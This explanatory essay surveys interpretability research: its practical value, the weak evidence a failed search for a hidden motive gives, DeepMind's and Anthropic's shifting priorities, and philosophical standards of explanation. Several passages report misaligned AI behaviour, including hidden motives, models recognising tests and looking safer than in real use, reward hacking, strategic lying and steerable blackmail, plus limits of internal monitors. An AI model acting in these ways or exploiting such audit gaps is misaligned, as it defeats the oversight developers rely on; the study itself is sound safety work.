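Google DeepMind gave autoencoders lower priority but still values them for unexpected discoveries. Its examples include features that show whether a model can recall facts about a person or place, and signs that a model plans ahead.

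It is hard to prove that a discovery needed the tool. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published cases in which researchers had used a natural language autoencoder to find a possible explanation for a model's odd behaviour, including the Claude model that answered English questions in other languages. When they described each behaviour to Claude Opus without mentioning the cause, it could guess the cause in all four cases. The tool may still have saved time by singling out one of several plausible explanations, but that is a smaller benefit than finding a cause nobody would have considered.

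### Influence outside the field

If the tools regularly helped people build better models, other researchers' papers should show it. In 2024, Marius Mosbach and colleagues analysed a network of more than 185,000 papers connected with two leading language-processing conferences and surveyed 138 researchers. Researchers outside interpretability often cited its work and said they valued it. Many new methods built on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers outside the field cited those findings without being driven by them. Orgad and colleagues describe this influence as mostly conceptual, since most citations don't link interpretability to a change in training, architecture or evaluation.

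Citations are an imperfect measure of practical use because an engineer who uses telemetry to find a bad layer has no reason to cite anyone. The conference papers also date from 2018 to 2023, before most of the tools in these tests existed.

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research more directly, by whether its findings lead people to take actions they would not otherwise have taken, towards a goal outside interpretability itself. They call such research actionable, and rate it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action works. The ROME method for editing facts scores high on both counts, while a paper whose results "could inform safety research" scores low.

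They blame the shortage of such work partly on incentives. Conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring a practical use, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Researchers also tend to study small models and simple tasks, and to compare their methods with one another instead of with prompting or fine-tuning. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. The share may well be higher elsewhere, since these researchers had chosen a workshop on that subject, though a single reviewer's objection was enough for a paper to be counted.

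Even methods that work may be hard to adopt, because most require access to a model's weights, specialised software and a good knowledge of how the network is built. The output may also be of little use to someone trying to fix a fault. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a developer who learns from an analysis that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" but still doesn't know what to change.

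## Relying on internals that are only partly understood

An engineer may know that a certain direction in a model's activations strongly affects how often the model flatters people, without knowing how the model computes that direction or what else depends on it. Most findings about large networks are partial in this way. Whether it is reasonable to act on such a finding depends mainly on how the engineer uses it and what happens if it is wrong.

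| Use | Example | What happens if the engineer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a cause to test | A feature for programming contests is active, so the engineer checks the model's code for hard-coded answers | The check finds nothing and wastes some time |
| Changing a behaviour that can be measured | Subtracting a direction to make a model less sycophantic | Tests show no improvement, or damage elsewhere, and the engineer undoes the change |
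| Vouching that a fault is absent | Approving a model because no feature for deception was active | People use a faulty model that its developers believe is safe |

### What an error costs

A tool that suggests causes can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose one in ten of its suggestions is right, and testing each one by editing the prompt costs $2. Finding a real cause then costs $20 on average. The engineer doesn't have to trust the tool, because they test each suggestion. This is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could use descriptions of activations that they had not trained to be faithful.

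Changing a behaviour puts more at stake, but the engineer can measure the result. After subtracting a sycophancy direction, they can count how often the model gives in to a user who is wrong, and test for side effects. The change may still fail on kinds of input that nobody tested. Fine-tuning carries the same risk, and nobody knows in detail how it changes a model either.

Vouching is different because the engineer has no later test to fall back on. If a search of the model's internals finds no fault, either there is none or the search missed it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive. A search would find the motive 15 per cent of the time, the top of the range that Noqta reported for AI agents using natural language autoencoders, and would raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of models without one. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive becomes

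(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.087

so it has fallen only from 10 to 8.7 per cent. If the search does find something, the chance rises to about 62 per cent. Neel Nanda has made the same point in words. In a passage quoted by Henry (2026) in *Whatever the Odds*, Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little".

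If a better search caught 90 per cent of hidden motives, finding nothing would lower the chance that the model has one to about 1 per cent. But engineers can measure a search's detection rate only on faults they already know about. Those faults are usually planted, and ones that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

### Why Google DeepMind gave up on full reverse engineering

Researchers once hoped for more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, January 2025) listed greater assurance about how AI systems behave among the promised benefits of progress in the field. Its co-authors included Nanda, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and David Bau, who helped design ROME. The three have since taken different views of what the field should do.

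Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress. Sparse autoencoders still left a significant error when they rebuilt activations, and it did not seem to be going away. Models had also started to work over many turns and use other software, which made their behaviour much harder to explain. Some researchers had built networks that are easier to interpret, but the team saw no sign that this would become efficient enough for the largest models.

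The team also saw new opportunities, because researchers can now directly study behaviours that earlier models did not show, such as reward hacking and recognising when they are being tested. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if very capable AI arrives in two to five years.

Its main recommendation is to choose a proxy task, a task on today's models that gives measurable feedback about progress towards a more distant goal. If the goal is to find hidden motives in future models, the proxy task might be to find a motive that other researchers have planted in a current model. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researcher that they had come closer to the goal. The team wants the result stated in terms of behaviour. It considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than finding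 that a feature has a causal effect and that its description mentions tests.

One experiment shows that partial knowledge of a model's internals can be useful. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a base model with a version trained to reason at length. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders a step. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. They guessed that the base model could already reconsider a step but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answer, used the reasoning model only to determine when to reconsider, and steered the base model to do so at those points. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, although nobody had worked out how either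 model reconsiders a step.

In another project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue present in every training example. After several methods failed, they removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning. This prevented emergent misalignment without changing the data. Both projects ended by measuring the model's behaviour, so a mistaken idea about its internals would probably have shown up as a poor result.

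Google DeepMind warns that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy task. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically. In the team's main example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, partial understanding was enough to show that ordinary tests made the model look safer than it was, but not to show how often it would misbehave in real use.

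### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Lindsey gives partly similar reasons for Anthropic's change a year later. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text is proving tractable. But Lindsey puts more weight on a growing need for internal evidence, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as described earlier. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate, and explaining them often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

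Google DeepMind called black-box methods surprisingly powerful and said it no longer believed that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous, while Anthropic expects black-box methods to weaken. An engineer can accept both views by trying the simplest method first and expecting it to fail more often in future. But internal evidence doesn't become more reliable because engineers need it more. Anthropic's white-box results were inconclusive on whether Claude Mythos 5 knew its targets were real, which is the sort of question Lindsey wants the team to answer.

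### Arguments for fuller understanding

At a workshop in December 2025, David Bau answered a question about Google DeepMind's post with a story about glassmaking (Bau (2025), *In Defense of Curiosity*). By 1600, craftsmen in Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles. Bau compares this work to pragmatic interpretability. In 1609, Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass for a telescope that magnified twenty times. He showed Venice's senators distant ships through it, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, though he had no practical reason to, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

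Bau accepts that practical work matters, and part of his laboratory's research aims at something like a lie detector for AI, though he considers it more important to help people learn from what AI systems know. In the talk, however, he defended the purely scientific aim of investigating what it means to think. He argued that AI now makes this possible because it gives researchers a second example of intelligence besides the human mind, and one they can take apart.

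A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long worked on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story is closer to Google DeepMind's position, which allows curiosity-driven research if it has a time limit and ends with a test of some prediction. The team aims for a sign of progress within two weeks. But its own post describes a project, led by Christina Lu and supervised by Lindsey, in which researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's assistant character is before finding a direction that seemed to represent it. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have led nowhere if it had begun with a proxy task.

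The story also leaves out how people knew the lenses worked. Someone who put on spectacles could tell at once whether the page was clearer. The senators could check the telescope by waiting a few hours until the ships were close enough to see without it. Galileo therefore had good reason to trust his telescope before he turned it on Jupiter. Researchers who examine a large network have few such checks on their tools. The nearest equivalent is probably to plant faults in a network and see whether the tools find them.

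Leo Gao of OpenAI defended full reverse engineering more directly in the same month, arguing that knowing the mechanism helps most when several explanations predict the same behaviour, as they may if a model is scheming. Gao and colleagues had trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in Python with the right kind of mark, they could find the few connections responsible. They checked these connections by switching off everything else and testing whether the model could still do the task. This gives full reverse engineering a measurable test of its own, but they estimated that such models need at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

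The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers follow pragmatists in judging every white-box method against black-box baselines, the methods that survive will be those that beat the baselines, whether or not they produced any understanding. This is a reasonable worry about which research gets funded, but it doesn't apply to an engineer repairing a model, who should use whichever method works best.

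### Cammarata's claim that neurons are already readable

This debate assumes that the parts of a network are hard to read. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputed that in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He had earlier helped produce some of the best-known evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, but he now thinks that he and others misread it.

The most famous of these neurons, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes it was responding to a V shape found in both. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames mostly on problems with the architecture. When he trained a network of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to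 the design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Language models also have neurons that seem to mix concepts, and Cammarata attributes most of these mixtures to gradual growth. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses were unrelated. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", since a neuron can mean one thing when positive and another when negative. About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

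He cautions that the 90 per cent depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. If the figure is roughly right, engineers could often study neurons directly instead of training a sparse autoencoder, which adds its own errors. Shone and Dunlap found some support for this. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

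*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, though he had written the year before, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), that the field's success stories were multiplying. *Media Monitor* also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

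Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because naming a neuron's job is much easier than explaining how thousands of neurons produce an answer together. In a companion paper, Curt Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tested how many neurons a model needs. In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by just 2.9 per cent. If 2 to 4 per cent of those 320 were not understood, as in the Qwen3-32B audit, each layer would use 6 to 13 unexplained neurons per token. Someone vouching for the model could not ignore those neurons, though an engineer looking for a likely cause could.

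The number of neurons needed also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token because it has so many more in total.

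testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. An explanation of a neuron is most valuable if it predicts what the model will do in a new situation better than reading the prompt would. The post therefore suggests testing the explanations on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get round its safety training. This matters most for vouching, because a fault that ordinary text brings out is likely to show up in ordinary tests anyway.

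### The view that mechanistic work is misguided

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Cammarata in a 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that neural networks are complex systems whose behaviour emerges from a huge number of interactions, and that a model whose weights fill a terabyte may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also pointed out that years of work had produced few practical results. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, lists their article among the critiques of mechanistic interpretability and estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time in the field.

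Their argument would hold even if every neuron had a clear label, because a list of a million labels is not a short explanation. It applies most strongly to attempts to understand a whole model. Engineers usually need to explain one fault, and understanding a small part of the mechanism can be enough. In the colour-of-grass experiment, for instance, tracing the connections of two features showed why only one of them affected the answer.

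Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend using internals, but working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and reading or changing those. Many of the probes and steering directions engineers already use fit this description, so in practice the pair's advice is close to Google DeepMind's. It also has the same weakness when someone has to vouch for a model, because a direction for dishonesty that works on known kinds of lies may miss an unfamiliar kind.

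### False confidence

A partial understanding of a network is most dangerous when engineers mistake it for a complete one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how probing, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The paper compares this to the experiment behind its title, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions.

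The comparison with the dead salmon is fair in one respect, because a search through enough candidates will turn up some matches by chance. If an engineer tests two million features and one in a thousand passes by luck, 2,000 of them will be false leads. But a dead salmon doesn't process the pictures at all, and a network with random weights does process its input. Random weights don't necessarily destroy the information in the input, so a probe can still recover some of it. Finding information with a probe therefore doesn't show that training taught the network to represent it. Engineers can check for this by running the same analysis on a copy with random weights and counting only what the trained network adds.

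Looking only at outputs can also give false confidence. Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, then confirm that it can no longer answer questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Here, examining internals helped cast doubt on a claim of safety. Using internals to support such a claim is harder, because a single hidden copy of the knowledge would make it false. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

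In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This matters because a method that would indicate low risk even if the risk were high provides no evidence that the risk is low. The review was not specifically about interpretability, so it doesn't show how much the white-box evidence contributed.

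METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to their safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its motives, so this reasoning doesn't require anyone to detect a hidden motive. It will stop applying once models are capable enough to carry out such a plan.

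## Whether this practice yields scientific understanding

Engineers can repair a network without knowing how it works. GPT-6 Astra's edit stopped a small Qwen model from looping, but nobody has shown why the loops start. Whether such work also gives scientific understanding depends on what counts as understanding. It could mean being able to predict what a system will do, control it, or explain how its parts produce its behaviour.

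The abilities to predict, explain and control something don't always go together. Astronomers can predict and explain an eclipse but can't prevent one. Astra's edit controls the looping without explaining it. In one of NVIDIA's training runs, uneven routing between experts appeared well before the loss diverged, so it might have served as a warning, but the team never found the cause.

### Accounts of explanation and understanding

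In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation should show what would have happened if something had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but turning its needle by hand doesn't bring one, so the needle's position doesn't explain the storm. An intervention tests an explanation fairly only if it affects the outcome solely through the thing it changes. Reading an activation with a probe is like reading a barometer. Activation patching and steering are interventions, but a steering direction that disturbs several features at once doesn't meet Woodward's condition.

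Carl Craver, who writes about neuroscience, holds that an explanation should describe a mechanism's parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the behaviour. He counts a part as belonging to the mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour and making the system perform the behaviour changes the part. In the colour-of-grass experiment, the question activated two features for green, but only one met both conditions, because suppressing the other did not change the answer.

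Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field is looking for the kind of explanation Craver describes, and that it is therefore a mistake to treat tests of a model's outputs as inferior to studies of its internals. Careful tests of unusual cases show what a mechanism has to explain, and the way a model fails can rule out some candidate mechanisms.

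In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt argues that scientists must also be able to use their theory, and that one sign of this is that they can predict roughly what will happen without doing the full calculation. For example, someone who knows that heat makes gas molecules move faster can see that the molecules will hit the walls of a sealed container harder, so the pressure will rise.

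An engineer with a model's weights can calculate any output exactly by running the model, but can seldom predict the output beforehand. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a strange science. Physicists look for equations that describe the world they observe, whereas interpretability researchers start with the equations and do experiments to understand them.

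Some debugging meets all three philosophers' standards. Qiu and Yao explained why training GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers failed by identifying the parts involved and replacing them one at a time. Their explanation also lets engineers predict similar failures wherever rounding errors are biased in one direction and activations stay similar from step to step. But the fault was in the arithmetic of training, where people had designed every part, and it is harder to explain what a network has learned.

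### A neuron for "doctor" or for "male"

Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with their model that translates into Spanish, which they trained on data with no female doctors and no men with other jobs. If an engineer finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form, that neuron might respond either to doctors or to men.

| Person in the sentence | If the neuron means "doctor" | If the neuron means "male" |
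|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active |
| Female nurse | Inactive | Inactive |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | Inactive | Active |

Only the first two kinds of people appear in the training data, and they don't distinguish the two readings. Intervening on the neuron with the same sentences doesn't distinguish them either. The neuron causes the masculine form under both readings, so suppressing it would remove that form whichever is right. The readings differ in what activates the neuron. If it responds to doctors, the model has a bias that an engineer may want to remove. If it responds to men, the model is following Spanish grammar, and suppressing the neuron would damage correct translations.

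The engineer therefore needs sentences about female doctors and male nurses. The neuron might be active for both, in which case neither interpretation is right. Lee and colleagues call an interpretation reproducible if it still holds on inputs unlike those it came from, and predictive if it specifies what should happen under untested conditions. In this example, the interpretation has to predict something that the other one doesn't.

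Williams and colleagues describe the same problem using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the thing inside the system, here the neuron, and its content is what it stands for, here doctors or men. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, so it is easy to assume that finding the vehicle also settles the content. Philosophers disagree about whether a vehicle gets its content from the inputs that activate it, the behaviour it produces, or its relations to other representations. An engineer who names features by reading the passages that activate them is in effect assuming that the inputs determine the content. For the look-alike features in Anthropic's test, that method did hardly better than chance at predicting which one would affect the model's reply.

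### Claims that a test could prove wrong

Earlier critics of the field objected to claims that no experiment could contradict. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that researchers relied too much on striking pictures and intuition. They took the idea that some neurons matter because they respond to one feature, and revised it until it was a good hypothesis.

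| Version | Hypothesis | What is wrong or right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Such neurons are the foundation of how networks work | "Foundation" is too vague to test |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, such neurons should exist | They could exist without mattering |
| Average | If the network needs them, deleting them should lower its accuracy | It tests a cause, but offers no rival explanation |
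| Strong | Deleting neurons for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective they are. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction for curves should do more damage | Rival explanations predict different results |

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether image networks need neurons that respond mainly to one class of image by penalizing such neurons during training. The networks largely didn't need them, and some performed better with fewer. Deleting the neurons from a trained network could not have shown this, because the rest of the network would already have adapted to them.

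They also recommend checking whether an explanation helps people, which is close to de Regt's condition. In 2017, Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that highlighting the parts of an image or question that supposedly mattered did not make people better at predicting a network's answers. A 2020 study of image classifiers found only a weak improvement.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards and find that none clearly meets all of them. They rate probing as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive, and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible. These ratings cover whole families, so a particular study may do better or worse. Barez and colleagues say the field's standards are still evolving.

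A repair can test an explanation, since the fault either goes away or it doesn't, but either result can be ambiguous. A successful repair often fits several explanations, as Peter Hase and colleagues' tests of fact editing showed. If steering fails, the explanation may be wrong, or the engineer may have chosen the wrong direction or strength. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in general in 1906, and it is a reason to decide beforehand which result would count against the explanation.

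### Many explanations for one small network

Even if a claim passes strict tests, rival claims may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of some very small networks. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answers 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks for the pair (1, 0) and for the pair (0, 1), and answers 1 if either is present. Both always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ. For the input (1, 1), both of the first algorithm's checks succeed and both of the second's fail.

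The researchers first looked for circuits, subsets of the network's neurons and connections that could compute XOR without the rest, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

In the other direction, they started with two algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They tested each place by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the matching change to the network's activations, and checking whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output. This is a strict form of activation patching. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

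As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings that could explain a network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on more logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. None of the networks had only one circuit reading.

The result shows that an explanation can pass the usual tests, even ones that include interventions, without being the only explanation that passes. We can't tell from it how serious the problem is in a language model. A language model has to do many things with its neurons, which may leave room for fewer explanations, but it also has far more neurons. The problem isn't confined to networks with a handful of neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone.

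Published explanations have also conflicted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point to two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues proposed a more complete account that unified the two.

### Whether there has to be one right explanation

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. A biologist can study an ecosystem, an animal, an organ or a cell, and none of these levels is the only real one. They apply this reasoning to a known problem with sparse autoencoders, in which a larger autoencoder splits one feature into several narrower ones. Unless there is a single correct list of features, the right size for the autoencoder depends on its purpose. An engineer filtering messages might need one feature for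 complaints, while one studying customer service might need separate features for late deliveries and broken goods.

This is a good answer to people who disagree about the level of detail, but it doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues. They deliberately kept the purpose and level of detail the same, so their explanations compete to describe the same steps. They suggest another comparison, with the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but always predict the same motion. A physicist can use either, but rival explanations of a network may agree only on the tested inputs. An engineer who picks the wrong one may find that a repair fails on other inputs.

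Two rival explanations can also both be partly right, because networks often do the same thing in more than one way. Suppose a signal can reach the output along path A or path B, and either is enough. In a test that keeps only one path, either path appears to explain the output fully. The paths are equally simple, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help. Switching them off one at a time reveals the redundancy, because the output stays the same each time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through an example with two such pathways and recommends more varied interventions as the main remedy. If several explanations still pass, it recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

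### Tools that find structure in untrained networks

Other critics test the tools on networks that have learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested the pixel highlights that feature attribution produces in this way. The paper gives the example of a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. If the weights are (3, 0), only the first input matters, and if they are (0.5, 2), the second matters more. An explanation of the model should therefore change when its weights do.

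Adebayo and colleagues therefore replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and compared the highlights. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which left nothing sensible to learn. Leavitt and Morcos recount that many methods produced nearly the same highlights despite these changes, and that these highlights often resembled the output of a program that only marks outlines. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names Guided Backpropagation as one that did not depend on the model's weights.

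*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later defended Guided Backpropagation, finding that the outcome of the test depends on the pictures. If a picture contains one object, it is reasonable to highlight its outline whether or not the method uses information from the model. When the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different results for a random network. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but doesn't prove that it is useless.

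*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on several copies with random weights, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network's score, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If 7 of 100 copies match it, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.079, and the researcher can't rule out that the score is unrelated to training.

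The paper used 100 random copies to test three claims about what language models represent:

| What the probe had to find | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive, in BERT | Every layer was much better | No layer was distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Accuracy peaked in the middle layers | Only the middle layers were better |
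| Where a place is on the map, in Pythia-160M | Even the starting lists for the tokens were much better | The final layers were better |

In the test on places, the copies had random transformer layers but kept the trained starting lists. A probe using only these lists explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. The model had learned something about geography in its layers, but comparing the probe's results with guessing would have exaggerated how much.

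Random layers can preserve what is in the input, so the other rows don't show that BERT lacks the information. An engineer who only wants to filter negative reviews can still use such a probe.

The paper also suggests less demanding controls, such as randomising only one block or shuffling the labels. But the test checks only whether the finding depends on what the network learned. The neuron in the translation example would pass easily, and the engineer would still be unsure whether it represented "doctor" or "male".

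### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Another way to check a method is to use it on a system people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, they knew the state of all 3,510 of its transistors and could remove any of them.

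Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated processor and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 were needed for only one or two of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and another game might well need them too. But someone who didn't know how processors work might conclude from the experiment that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

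Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had a direct role in setting that brightness. An automatic summary of all the activity picked out real signals, including the processor's clock, but revealed little about how the processor handles information. A computer engineering student would instead explain that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to the arithmetic unit and stores the result.

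The "provocative" feature, which increased two different faults in OpenAI's study, could be like the transistors that Donkey Kong needed to boot but that weren't specific to the game. Removing the feature might still be a good repair, but that wouldn't show that its function is to produce either fault.

Jonas and Kording also discuss the idea, from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay on whether a biologist could fix a radio, that understanding something means being able to fix it. But people can fix a radio by swapping parts until it plays, and an engineer can likewise debug a network without understanding it. A stricter version requires describing a part so accurately that an artificial replacement would work in its place. An engineer could test an explanation of part of a network by replacing that part with a short program written from the explanation. If the model behaves as before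 on new inputs, the explanation has captured what that part contributes.

The microprocessor study can show only so much about neural networks. Jonas and Kording only started the games, and they think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the processor had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can often isolate an operation, for example by comparing prompts that differ only in the name of a country. They can also copy activations between runs, which is a more precise change than removing a part. The study doesn't show that interpretability methods fail, but there is little reason to trust a method's account of an unknown mechanism if it has never recovered a known one.

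### Idealised models and engineering knowledge

Scientific explanations are seldom complete, though critics sometimes write as if they have to be. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. That is false of every real gas, but the law still explains why a bicycle tyre gets harder in the sun. Treating features as directions is a similar simplification. Leaving out most of a network's detail is therefore not a flaw in itself, and a person couldn't use an explanation that included all of it.

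Physicists know when the ideal gas law stops working, such as when a gas is close to becoming a liquid, and they have better equations for those conditions. Engineers, by contrast, seldom know in advance which inputs will make a steering direction fail. Identifying those inputs would do more to make the direction a scientific model than adding detail would.

Another reply is that engineers have their own kind of knowledge, which doesn't need to meet the standards of physics. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, argued this in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). One of his examples is the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926. They systematically varied the blades' shape and measured the results, which gave aircraft designers data they could use without a full theory of propellers. The Qwen team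 similarly learned where to put a gate by comparing variants.

This is real knowledge that other engineers can check and build on. But it doesn't explain why the best variant works, and without an explanation it is hard to tell whether the result will carry over to a very different network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the practical outlook but warns that a method can look useful by chance. A benchmark of usefulness therefore also needs an estimate of uncertainty and a control, such as the random features in OpenAI's steering tests.

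### What makes one explanation better than another

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer one that is simple, covers many cases or predicts something new. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such qualities from several philosophers and apply them to interpretability. They argue that these qualities are signs of truth and not just matters of taste.

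One of them is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. A bad explanation can survive any result because someone can keep adding exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give each explanation a score:

score = log(probability of the observations, if the explanation is right) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise its score. Suppose an explanation takes 10 bits to write down and gives the observations a probability of one in eight. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus the length in bits, or −3 − 10 = −13. Adding an exception raises the probability to one half but takes another 5 bits, so the score falls to −1 − 15 = −16 despite the better fit.

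Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that sparse autoencoders and circuits fall short of these standards in some important ways. Researchers can keep enlarging an autoencoder's list of features to improve the fit, and some features may barely affect the model's output. Researchers usually explain one circuit at a time, without saying how it relates to others or which circuits to expect in a new network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how any evolved. Explanations based on induction heads are better, because these heads take part in many tasks.

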